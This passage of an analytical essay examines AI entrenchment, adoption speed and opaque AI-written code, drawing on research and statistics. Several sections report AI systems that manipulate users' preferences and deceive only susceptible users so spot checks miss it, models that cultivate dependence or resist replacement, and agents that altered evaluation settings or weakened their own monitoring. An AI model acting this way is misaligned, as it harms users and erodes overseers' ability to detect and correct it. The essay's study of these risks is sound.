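Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training procedures would lead a system to exploit this kind of opportunity. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between "defecting", which always earned half a point more in the current round, and "cooperating", which added a full point to the next round. The researchers wanted a short-sighted agent that counted only the current round and so had no reason to change its surroundings. Such an agent should always defect.

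Ordinary short-sighted learners did so. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. The reward was the same and each learner still counted only the present, but selection favoured learners whose earlier choices had improved their later rounds. Agents trained with Q-learning, another common method, cooperated in three of five runs without any selection.

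The team also built a toy news recommender in which showing a story increased simulated readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Over twenty runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed the readership and its interests faster. Rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the recommender. The researchers had built the drift in readers' interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that a training method can speed it up.

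*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gave simulated users more realistic tastes, using a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be able to satisfy. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a whole sequence of recommendations. The long-term recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for the short-term one. But when the researchers judged the same recommendations by users' initial tastes, the long-term recommender scored -0.08, against 1.99 for the short-term one. It had increased engagement by drawing users towards tastes that made them easier to predict.

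A third recommender, penalized for shifting users' preferences, scored 6.21 by their original preferences and 5.28 on engagement. Its engagement score was about 30 percent lower than the far-sighted system's, which a company that depends on engagement might not accept. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a far-sighted system would gain from shifting preferences, and that real users may behave differently.

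### From clicks to conversation

Later theoretical work explained why better training alone might not remove the incentive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if a recommender showed him some. The first recommendation scores −100 because Bob hates it, and each later one scores 100 because his tastes have changed. Ten recommendations total 800 points, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction, measured as he feels it at the time, will convert him.

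Holding the system to Bob's original preferences fixes this case, but if he already believes in conspiracies when the developer measures his preferences, the system has an incentive to keep him that way. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining a good outcome for someone whose preferences change. All of them either permit unwanted influence or are so cautious that they would have the system do nothing in many settings.

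With language models, researchers could look for the effect in text. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem.

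Real people also sometimes reward an AI for influence that does them no good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025) had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured intentions after one conversation, so we don't know how many would have come back.

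In the largest study of actual use, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or in which users handed over decisions that depended on their values. Each kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. However, users gave much lower ratings when they had acted on the assistant's words and then regretted it, which suggests that people disapprove of this kind of influence once they notice it.

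Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is used in training to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, choosing the answers with the highest scores changed the frequency of such replies little. This counts against the idea that ordinary training strongly encourages dependence, but it also means that the preference model's scores did little to prevent it.

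Outside the laboratory, a recommender can make a temporary change last without planning ahead. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a content-moderation campaign for the public good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their new behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and the users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The same kind of retraining moved the sports forecast from 60 to 64.3. The experiment gives no reason to think that the recommender was steering users.

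### An adviser that can only talk

These studies measure influence at one moment or over a short series of choices. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) examines a long relationship with an adviser that can only send messages. Oberman argues that a person's readiness to ignore such an adviser changes with use, so being free to ignore it may not make it safe. For example, someone who follows driving directions for a year may no longer be able to find the way alone.

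The model tracks reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the adviser either answers as helpfully as it can or "cultivates", which means sending a slightly less useful message that builds dependence. Reliance then changes as follows:

new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the message builds it (η = 0 for a plain answer). The adviser's reward is the person's approval. Cultivating reliance immediately lowers approval by c, but a more reliant person questions the adviser less and approves more, which adds α times the level of reliance to approval in every later round.

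In Oberman's numerical example, c is 0.1, η is 0.01, α is 1, reliance does not fade, and the adviser values each round 5 percent less than the one before. The first cultivating message raises reliance from zero to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in each remaining round. After discounting, these gains total 0.097 in a fifteen-round session, less than the message's cost of 0.1, and 0.102 in a sixteen-round session. The best policy is therefore to answer honestly in the shorter session and cultivate in the longer one, even though the adviser and its reward are the same in both.

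In Oberman's formulas, if the relationship has no end date, the adviser cultivates the person's reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows it about 47 percent of the time, and then simply answers. If the adviser discounts later rounds by only 1 percent, it continues until reliance reaches about 90 percent. Inspecting the adviser on its first day would reveal nothing, because no single message does much harm and the person does not yet rely on it.

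In the model, a fixed limit on reliance restricts how much control the person can lose through the advice, and wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes its reason to cultivate reliance. Neither safeguard reverses what has already happened, such as the sale of a house on bad advice. The model leaves out the decline of unaided skill, which would occur even if the adviser had no reason to encourage it.

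The result depends on some strong assumptions. In the model, reliance grows with cultivation regardless of the advice's quality, so the person cannot learn to distrust a bad adviser. Oberman also assumes that approval rises with reliance. Cultivation carries a penalty at first in the model, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the flattering answers immediately. If building dependence carries no penalty, the threshold disappears and an adviser has reason to do it even in a short session, so the fifteen-round limit would offer no protection against flattery.

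### Would almost any goal do?

Oberman's adviser cultivates reliance because its particular reward favors doing so. An older and broader argument holds that most objectives give an agent reason to keep its influence and avoid being replaced, because an agent that is switched off can't pursue its objective, whether that is selling coffee or settling claims. On this view, staying in place is an *instrumental goal*, one that serves many different final goals.

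Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to a single outcome, or avoid it, which leaves three other outcomes available. If someone assigns values to the four outcomes at random, reaching the best one requires avoiding shutdown three times out of four. They proved general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. For most reward functions, the optimal policy tends to keep more options available.

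The theorem concerns optimal agents in environments with certain symmetries, and what counts as "most" depends on how one draws the rewards. As Oberman notes, David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney argue that the theorem's conclusion relies heavily on this choice. Developers choose objectives rather than drawing them at random. A company that trains an agent to settle claims, for example, chooses a reward and a set of examples, and the trained agent may not maximise any simple reward.

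In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are chosen at random, and uses decision theory to work out what such an agent would tend to do if it were rational. He finds that it would favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the biases at best weakly support predictions of catastrophe. They matter more for entrenchment, because an agent that avoids replacement usually keeps more choices open. But the biases may be slight, and an agent inclined to avoid replacement may not be able to.

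An agent's incentive to avoid being replaced also depends on the period its reward covers. The insurance agent gains nothing from still being in the office next year if its training rewards each claim separately, but it could lose a great deal of reward by being replaced if the reward covers the office's performance over five years. Turner's theorem and Oberman's model both require an agent that gives weight to the future, and Krueger's experiments suggest that developers can create one without intending to.

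In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an agent built to pursue one long-run objective single-mindedly would be ineffective long before it was dangerous. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations trust a system with important work only after it has behaved sensibly in less important work, so a system that pursued its objective this crudely would fail early.

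The essay's account of slow learning strengthens this reply. AlphaZero, a chess program, improved within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars learned through a similar loop of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. To learn how to make insurance offices dependent on it, an agent would need to observe many offices over several years or have a very good simulation of them.

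Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about agents with grand objectives, such as the paperclip robot, whose faults are obvious. They are probably too optimistic about agents that learn from people's approval, because such an agent's influence can make people more satisfied with it. A flattering adviser, for example, would do well in an early trial that only asked users what they thought. Long-run objectives are also not unusual in business. According to the 2022 simulation study, optimising for long-term engagement was already a growing trend among recommender systems, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. Those systems have narrow goals and a vast supply of feedback, so they can be effective without resembling the robot.

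### When firms already do it

Companies have long tried to make their products hard to leave. In 1987 the economist Paul Klemperer analysed markets in which customers pay a cost to change supplier. Firms in these markets charge little at first to win customers, and more once those customers are tied in. Oberman points out that the adviser's choice between cultivating and answering has the same structure, except that the adviser seeks approval instead of money.

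Firms also try to influence the law. In 2002 American tax-software companies agreed to offer free filing to lower-income taxpayers, and in return the Internal Revenue Service agreed not to build a competing service. Justin Elliott and Paul Kiel reported for ProPublica in 2019 that Intuit, which makes TurboTax, had lobbied for about twenty years to stop the government from offering one. Taxpayers' habits would have slowed the adoption of a public service anyway, but Intuit made it harder to establish one by responding to each attempt.

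Purposeful entrenchment is therefore not new. When the tool does the optimising, however, perhaps no one chose the strategy. A company that plans to trap its customers has to discuss the plan, which creates emails that a court can read and gives employees a chance to object. If training on approval has taught an agent to make customers dependent on it, the supplier may know no more about this than the customers do. An investigator would have to detect it from how the agent acts, and Williams and Carroll found that such behaviour can be confined to a few susceptible users.

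A tool can also tailor its influence far more finely than a contract can. Intuit needed one policy for the whole country, whereas an agent could adjust message by message, being brisk with a confident clerk and reassuring with a nervous one. It might also entrench itself in ways that harm its maker, for example by encouraging a dependence that later leads to lawsuits.

Still, the tool usually gets its objective from a company, and its reach depends on that company's position. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe *performative power*, a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions, and suggest that this measure could inform antitrust cases. A recommender with a few hundred users can't change public taste much, however strongly its training rewards steering. A company that discovers the problem can retrain the model if it is willing to lose the engagement.

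Perhaps the most likely early case is an agent that resists removal because its supplier told it to reduce cancellations. The supplier could let the agent work out how, and the resistance would not require instrumental reasoning or accidents of training. Suppliers have long wanted to keep their customers, but here the supplier might not know which methods the agent had found.

### Resistance that responds

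A goal-directed system can create passive obstacles to reversal. If an agent steers claims away from the slow assessors until they are out of practice, their loss of skill is as passive an obstacle as the fixed price of reversal in Arthur's market. Most of the effects in the recommender studies are also passive. Users' tastes have changed and may be slow to change back, but nothing actively prevents them from doing so if the platform closes.

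Active resistance appears in Oberman's model when reliance fades by itself. In some cases Oberman computed, the adviser's best policy is to cultivate reliance whenever it falls below a certain level and stop when it rises above that level. In others, the adviser never stops cultivating it. If the insurance manager encouraged her clerks to decide more claims alone, an agent with the first policy would respond to their falling reliance by becoming more agreeable or more indispensable, which would undo some of her effort.

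The adviser acts only through its messages, so it cannot respond once the manager cancels the subscription. An agent that resists only through conversation can therefore obstruct a gradual withdrawal but not a sudden one. The two kinds of resistance are more serious together than alone, because the passive obstacles may force her to withdraw gradually. If nobody in the office can assess a claim unaided, she has to keep the agent for months while she trains people, and it is still talking to them during that time.

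None of the experiments with simulated or real users tested this, since nobody in them was trying to remove the system. OpenAI provided stronger evidence that agents interfere with correction when it disclosed in 2026 that some of its agents had altered evaluation settings or weakened the monitoring of their own work. These cases show that an agent can change the checks on its work as well as carry out its task, so describing AI as a passive tool is incomplete. But an agent that disables a monitor to finish a job has interfered with the oversight of that job. An engineer can restore the setting, and no office has reorganised its work around the change. The interference would count as entrenchment only if it left the agent harder to replace after the task was over.

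## Speed: how fast AI spreads and how fast mistakes are corrected

An engineer who notices that an agent has switched off a monitor can turn the monitor back on the same day. The insurance manager would need a year or more to train new assessors, and other offices might buy the same agent in the meantime. AI may spread so quickly that many people come to depend on it before anyone discovers what is wrong with it.

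### What slows adoption down

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI improves much faster than it spreads. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish *invention*, when researchers develop methods such as the language model, from *innovation*, when companies turn those methods into products, and *adoption*, when people and firms start using the products. They think that both the benefits and the harms come mainly from use, so a sudden breakthrough in a laboratory would not disprove their view.

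Building a useful product takes time because much of what an organisation knows is not written down. For example, an experienced assessor may know which local garages pad their repair bills. A developer has to learn such things one office at a time, and privacy rules may stop it from using what it learned in one office at the next.

Safety testing adds further delay where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program made by the hospital-software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's own diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reason complex models spread slowly in medicine. But hundreds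 of American hospitals were already using the program when Andrew Wong and colleagues published its failure rate in 2021, so the need for testing had not delayed it much.

Adoption also takes time because organisations have to change. Paul David, the economist who wrote about the QWERTY keyboard, found that electric motors barely affected American productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Owners who redesigned their factories could work out the new methods only by trying them, industry by industry.

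These limits are weakest where one person can start using a tool without asking anybody. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A student or a freelance translator can also use AI without waiting for an organisation. The limits might also stop applying if AI could reorganise a business by itself, and the joint statement with the *AI 2027* team makes an exception for strong AGI.

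### How fast AI is spreading

The essay's adoption figures date from August 2024, when a survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. Most used it occasionally, so people used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Generative AI reached 40 percent of adults in two years, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this shows AI is spreading faster, because computers were expensive and the comparison leaves out how many hours people spent using each technology.

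Bick, Blandin and Deming have repeated the survey every quarter. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* now puts the share of adults under 65 who use generative AI at 45 percent in August 2024 and 62 percent in spring 2026. The share of working hours spent using it is smaller and less steady. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that this share rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. For August 2026, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* gives 60.8 percent of adults, 40.5 percent of workers and 5.3 percent of working hours.

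Estimates of AI use depend on what is measured. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 18 percent for a similar period, or 32 percent if larger firms are given more weight. Over half of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer parts of the business. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports a Gallup finding that 52 percent of workers used AI in their jobs. This figure is higher partly because many people use AI at firms that have no policy of using it.

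The most recent trend for firms comes from a WeWork analysis of the Census data, included in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. The table shows how long each measure would take to double if it kept growing at the same rate.

| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Later | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (spring 2026) | 3.7 years |
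| Working hours that involve it | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (spring 2026) | about 2.5 years |
| Firms that use AI | 17.7% (January 2026) | 21.7% (July 2026) | 1.7 years |

With the August figure of 5.3 percent, the doubling time for working hours would be nearly five years. Adoption by firms has sometimes grown faster. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculates that it grew by 68 percent in a year under an older, narrower Census question, a doubling time of 16 months. But Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the share of Americans working at firms that used AI fell by a percentage point in late 2025, with the sharpest drop at the largest businesses.

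Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" in a column reprinted as Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In more than four fifths of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but there are hardly any tasks for which most workers use it. Adoption among medical secretaries is 17 percent, against the 61 percent predicted from the content of their work. Bick and colleagues point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in this kind of work, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. They also found that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, so adoption may deepen even without new users.

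None of these measures of use doubles every six months, but some measures of supply do. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling every year. Growth in capacity doesn't always mean more use, because some of it goes to larger models doing the same work. But some probably goes to a few very heavy users, who would barely change a count of people or firms. The AI Futures Project expects these users to set the pace.

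### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why the pace matters in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In her first month with the agent, the insurance manager can drop it with one email, but she has no reason to. If she learns four years later that it undervalues flood claims, she will have no assessors to take over its work.

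Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to find and fix, and keeping alternatives open. He did not think better forecasting would solve his dilemma, which applies to any technology, including those that spread slowly. Faster adoption shortens the period in which change is still easy.

Rapid adoption may also reveal some problems sooner. If the agent badly misjudges one claim in ten thousand, a thousand offices will see a hundred bad cases long before ten offices would. Other harms take a fixed time to appear, however many people are exposed. Rapid adoption is most dangerous with these harms, because more offices are exposed before anyone notices. Suppose assessors lose their judgement after three years without practice. The first office to adopt the agent will find this out only after three years. By then, 64 times as many offices will have the agent if use doubles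 every six months, but only about one and a half times as many if it doubles every five years.

### Doubling time and correction time

The comparison can be put in a formula. If use doubles every D months, and a correction takes effect T months after people recognise a problem, then use grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(T/D)

If a mistake takes 24 months to correct, use that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in that time, while use that doubles every five years grows about 1.3-fold. This growth depends only on the ratio of the correction time to the doubling time, so halving the correction time reduces it as much as making use take twice as long to double.

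The formula assumes that growth is constant, that news of the problem doesn't put buyers off, that the correction works everywhere at once, and that reversal gets harder in proportion to use. Constant growth is the least realistic assumption. Sixteen times 6.3 percent of working hours is slightly more than 100 percent, and the share of adults who use AI can't even double. Only something still uncommon, such as a new kind of agent in a single industry, can grow sixteen-fold.

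| Time to correct | Growth if use doubles every 6 months | Every 20 months | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1.1-fold | 1.04-fold | 1.01-fold |
| 24 months | 16-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 40 months | 102-fold | 4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 80 months | over 10,000-fold | 16-fold | 2.5-fold |

Mistakes can sometimes be corrected within weeks. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably contributed to the crash. Five weeks later, on 10 June, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the first circuit breakers for individual shares, which pause trading when a price moves too far. The harm was sudden and public, the regulator already had the power to act, and nobody had to give up automated trading.

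The longer times in the table come from the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants, were due to begin 24 months later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date is 40 months after the law entered into force and about 80 months after the original proposal.

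Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 13.5 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. At that rate, use doubles about every 21 months, so it would slightly more than double in the 24 months that lawmakers originally allowed and nearly quadruple in 40 months. This is only a rough guide, because most of these firms do not use AI for anything the Act classes as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems include record-keeping and human oversight, and do not require anyone to remove a system. But high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, so each month of delay adds to the number that may avoid them.

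If use spreads at the pace of ordinary firms, it grows 16-fold during an 80-month correction, as much as something that doubles every six months grows during a two-year correction. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that adoption is slow but too optimistic about correction, if lawmaking is slower still. Some lawmaking is faster, such as the ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, which was also part of the July 2026 amendment and took effect a little over four months later. Few respectable businesses depended on such apps, which probably made a short deadline easier to accept.

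### How speed loosens lock-in

Rapid progress also gives customers reasons to leave. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye summarise work by the research group Epoch AI on the price of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games, and estimate that this price falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The annual fall is 75-fold when a level of performance is new and less than 5-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

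A cheaper rival weakens lock-in by increasing what a customer gains by leaving. Suppose the insurance office pays $100,000 a year for its model, and moving its case histories and instructions to another supplier would cost $60,000. After a year, a rival offers an equally good model for a thirteenth of the price, or about $7,700. The move would pay for itself in eight months. If another rival cuts the price by the same proportion a year later, moving again would save the office only about $7,100 a year, and it would need more than eight years to recover the cost. Once the bill is small, further price cuts do little to weaken lock-in, and only a much better product would justify the trouble of moving.

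The office may not have to move even the first time. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) points out that the leading companies' own models are quickly getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. He therefore thinks that open models, which anyone can download, threaten those companies less than people suppose. A customer can get most of the saving by upgrading to its current supplier's next model.

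Customers' behavior seems to fit this. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* and found that over the previous year 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, 23 percent had not changed models, and only 11 percent had changed supplier. The sample was small and Menlo is not neutral, but the result would be hard to explain if customers just chose the lowest price. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone would stay with a supplier when a competitor is better and cheaper. Customers probably stay because their supplier will soon be better and cheaper too, and already has their files.

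Suppliers can also use low prices to lock customers in. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, noted that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. That would match the pattern Klemperer described, in which firms charge little until their customers are tied in. Open models limit how far a supplier could then raise its prices. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. An office content with last year's quality could switch to one of these, if it can export its case histories.

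None of this makes it easier to stop using AI altogether. If an assessor costs $30 a claim and the agent costs $1, a further fall to 8 cents barely changes how much the insurer saves by using the agent. The low price matters more because it makes new uses affordable. The manager might have the agent reread every old claim each night for signs of fraud, which no insurer ever paid people to do. If she then drops AI, she has no earlier way of doing this work to return to.

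There are some signs of dependence on AI as a category. According to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*, the US Chamber of Commerce found in 2026 that 78 percent of small businesses using AI thought limited access would slow their growth. But the Chamber lobbies for business, and the firms were predicting the effects of a loss they had not experienced. A survey listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* comes closer to measuring whether people could manage without AI. One in five American workers said that AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Many of them could presumably hand it back today, but that gets harder as those colleagues move on to other work.

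Entrenchment can therefore weaken at one of the three levels while it grows at another. An office may replace a model within months but keep the same supplier for years, and each cheaper model makes AI as a whole harder to give up. Frequent model replacement doesn't show that AI is unusually easy to remove.

Rapid replacement also both helps and hinders correction. A biased model may disappear before any regulator acts, and a substantial redesign can bring an exempt system under the AI Act's duties. But researchers have to test the replacement from scratch. A buyer can't tell from Laurito and colleagues' study, for example, whether today's models still prefer machine-written text.

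### When speed creates a threshold

Suppose a region has a thousand insurance offices, and 50 of them use an AI agent when someone discovers a serious fault in it. A rule against the agent takes 24 months to come into force. The region still has enough spare assessors, including recently retired ones, to take over the claims of 250 offices.

If use doubles every five years, 66 offices will have the agent when the rule takes effect, and the spare assessors can easily cover them. If it doubles every six months, 800 offices will have the agent, and 550 of them will have nobody to assess their claims. If the doubling time is shorter than a little over ten months, there will be too few spare assessors, and the government would probably postpone the rule.

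That would be a serious failure, but it might not be permanent. If colleges can train enough assessors for another hundred offices a year, the shortage ends in five and a half years. The region has paid more and waited longer because the agent spread quickly, which is a difference of degree. The damage would last only if the region also lost its ability to train assessors, for example because the teachers had retired and no students had enrolled since. Each year of delay would then make the next attempt harder, even if the agent had stopped spreading.

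Slow adoption does not protect against this kind of loss. When a technology spreads over forty years, the people who know the old way retire and nobody replaces them, which is partly why no city could now go back to horses. After a rapid change, many of the displaced assessors are still alive, living nearby and only a few years out of practice. A technology that spreads fast may therefore be easier to reverse than one that spreads slowly, if people correct it sooner.

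Speed alone therefore makes AI different from earlier technologies only in degree. It produces a threshold when AI use outgrows the remaining capacity to do the work without AI before a correction arrives, and that capacity then disappears faster than people can rebuild it. Overall American adoption is too slow to meet the first condition if a correction takes two years, though a single occupation might meet it, especially if the correction takes as long as the AI Act's. The second condition depends on whether people keep the knowledge and staff to do the work themselves, which the speed of adoption does not determine.

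## Opacity: whether people can understand and replace what AI has built

People can lose that knowledge even while they use an AI system every day if they stop reading what it produces. Suppose the insurance agent has been in the office for three years. It values flood claims lower than the old assessors did, and nobody can find out why. It has also written the program that sorts incoming claims, a forty-page procedure for disputes and thousands of case notes, and hardly anyone has read them.

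The agent's model is opaque because nobody can trace its valuations back to reasons, even with full access to its parameters. The program, the procedure and the notes are opaque only because nobody has studied them. When the manager cancels the agent, she also stops using its model. She has to work out which flood claims to reopen, but she can replace the agent without learning what was wrong inside it. The program and the notes stay in the office, and whoever takes over has to understand them or start again.

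Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treat opacity mainly as something that slows adoption, because complex models such as the sepsis program are hard to test. This is a good argument about opaque models, which a cautious insurer can decline to buy, but it is weaker for opaque code, which builds up after the purchase through small changes that each pass their tests.

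### How unread code builds up

Suppose four employees know the claims program well. Any of them could make a typical change in a day, but the agent takes an hour, so they give it the work. The agent rewrites a fifth of the program each year, and nobody reads the new parts. After three years, the remaining employees know only about half of the program in use. If one employee has left each year, only one person still knows that half.

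A change that once took a day might now take that person a week, most of it spent working out what the code does. The agent still needs an hour, so its advantage has grown even though it has not improved, and the next change is even more likely to go to it. New employees, who will never edit the program, have no reason to learn it.

Software researchers call the resulting shortfall *cognitive debt*. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) defines it for an individual as understanding a system too poorly to do a particular task, so the size of the debt depends on the task. The employees may understand the program well enough to ask the agent for changes, and discover how little they know only when they try to work without the agent. The paper also cites a study that proposes a similar cycle, in which delegation weakens people's ability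 to work alone and so leads to more delegation. That study, a survey of 299 students, found only that routine reliance on AI was associated with less reflection.

### The precedent of COBOL

Even before AI, organisations relied on software that was hard to understand and replace. Many banks and governments still run programs in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. In April 2020, when the pandemic overwhelmed New Jersey's unemployment system, Governor Phil Murphy publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. Replacing such systems is possible but expensive. Reuters reported in 2017 that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had spent five years and more than a billion Australian dollars replacing its core banking software.

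COBOL was caught in much the same loop. Few young programmers learned it because there was little new work in it, and owners avoided new work in it because few programmers knew it. But the shortage of programmers also slowed the programs' growth. When every change is risky and expensive, owners change as little as they can, and a retired programmer who comes back after ten years will recognise most of the code. An AI agent keeps making changes cheaply even when nobody is keeping track of the code, so the program moves further from what anyone remembers.

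The programmers who wrote COBOL systems once understood them, but perhaps nobody has ever understood the code an agent writes. An organization can also end up with code that nobody there understands within a month, rather than over a working lifetime. On the other hand, language models can read and explain both COBOL and their own code, and the COBOL programmers' employers had no machine that could do this.

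### What programmers know about code that AI wrote

Oertel and colleagues had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java program by themselves and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked them to find the errors without help.

| | Own code | Written with AI | Never seen |
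|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

People who had used AI knew less about the program than people usually know about code they wrote themselves, but clearly more than people who had no part in writing it. They had also finished it in about fifteen minutes instead of twenty-five, saving ten minutes and losing half a minute. That is an excellent result for one short program, and the difference between own code and AI code was only just statistically significant. The participants who relied most on the chatbot and engaged least with the task understood much less. One, whose code had passed its tests, called the rest "a problem for my future self".

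Agents that edit files directly seem to leave people knowing less about their own code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent, and half used a chatbot. The chatbot was a small model that offered only short, generic snippets, which participants had to paste in themselves. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about the code they had produced. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which means the average agent user scored below nearly four fifths of the chatbot users.

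Both groups then had to extend their games without the agent. The agent users did about as well as the chatbot users, but they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot users did better. Good code can therefore partly make up for an author's weaker understanding of it, and vice versa, at least for a twenty-minute task on a small website.

AI can also stop people from learning skills they need for later work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks in an unfamiliar Python library and then a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without one averaged 67 percent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The group with AI was not significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the gap was widest on questions about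 debugging, the skill people most need for checking an agent's code.

Scores differed widely with how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the tasks took 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent. A few who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. These groups were small, and because the developers chose their own methods, the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found something similar among students who added features to an existing program with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Copilot improved the students' work but did not improve or noticeably harm their understanding, and the students who understood the most kept going back to inspect the code.

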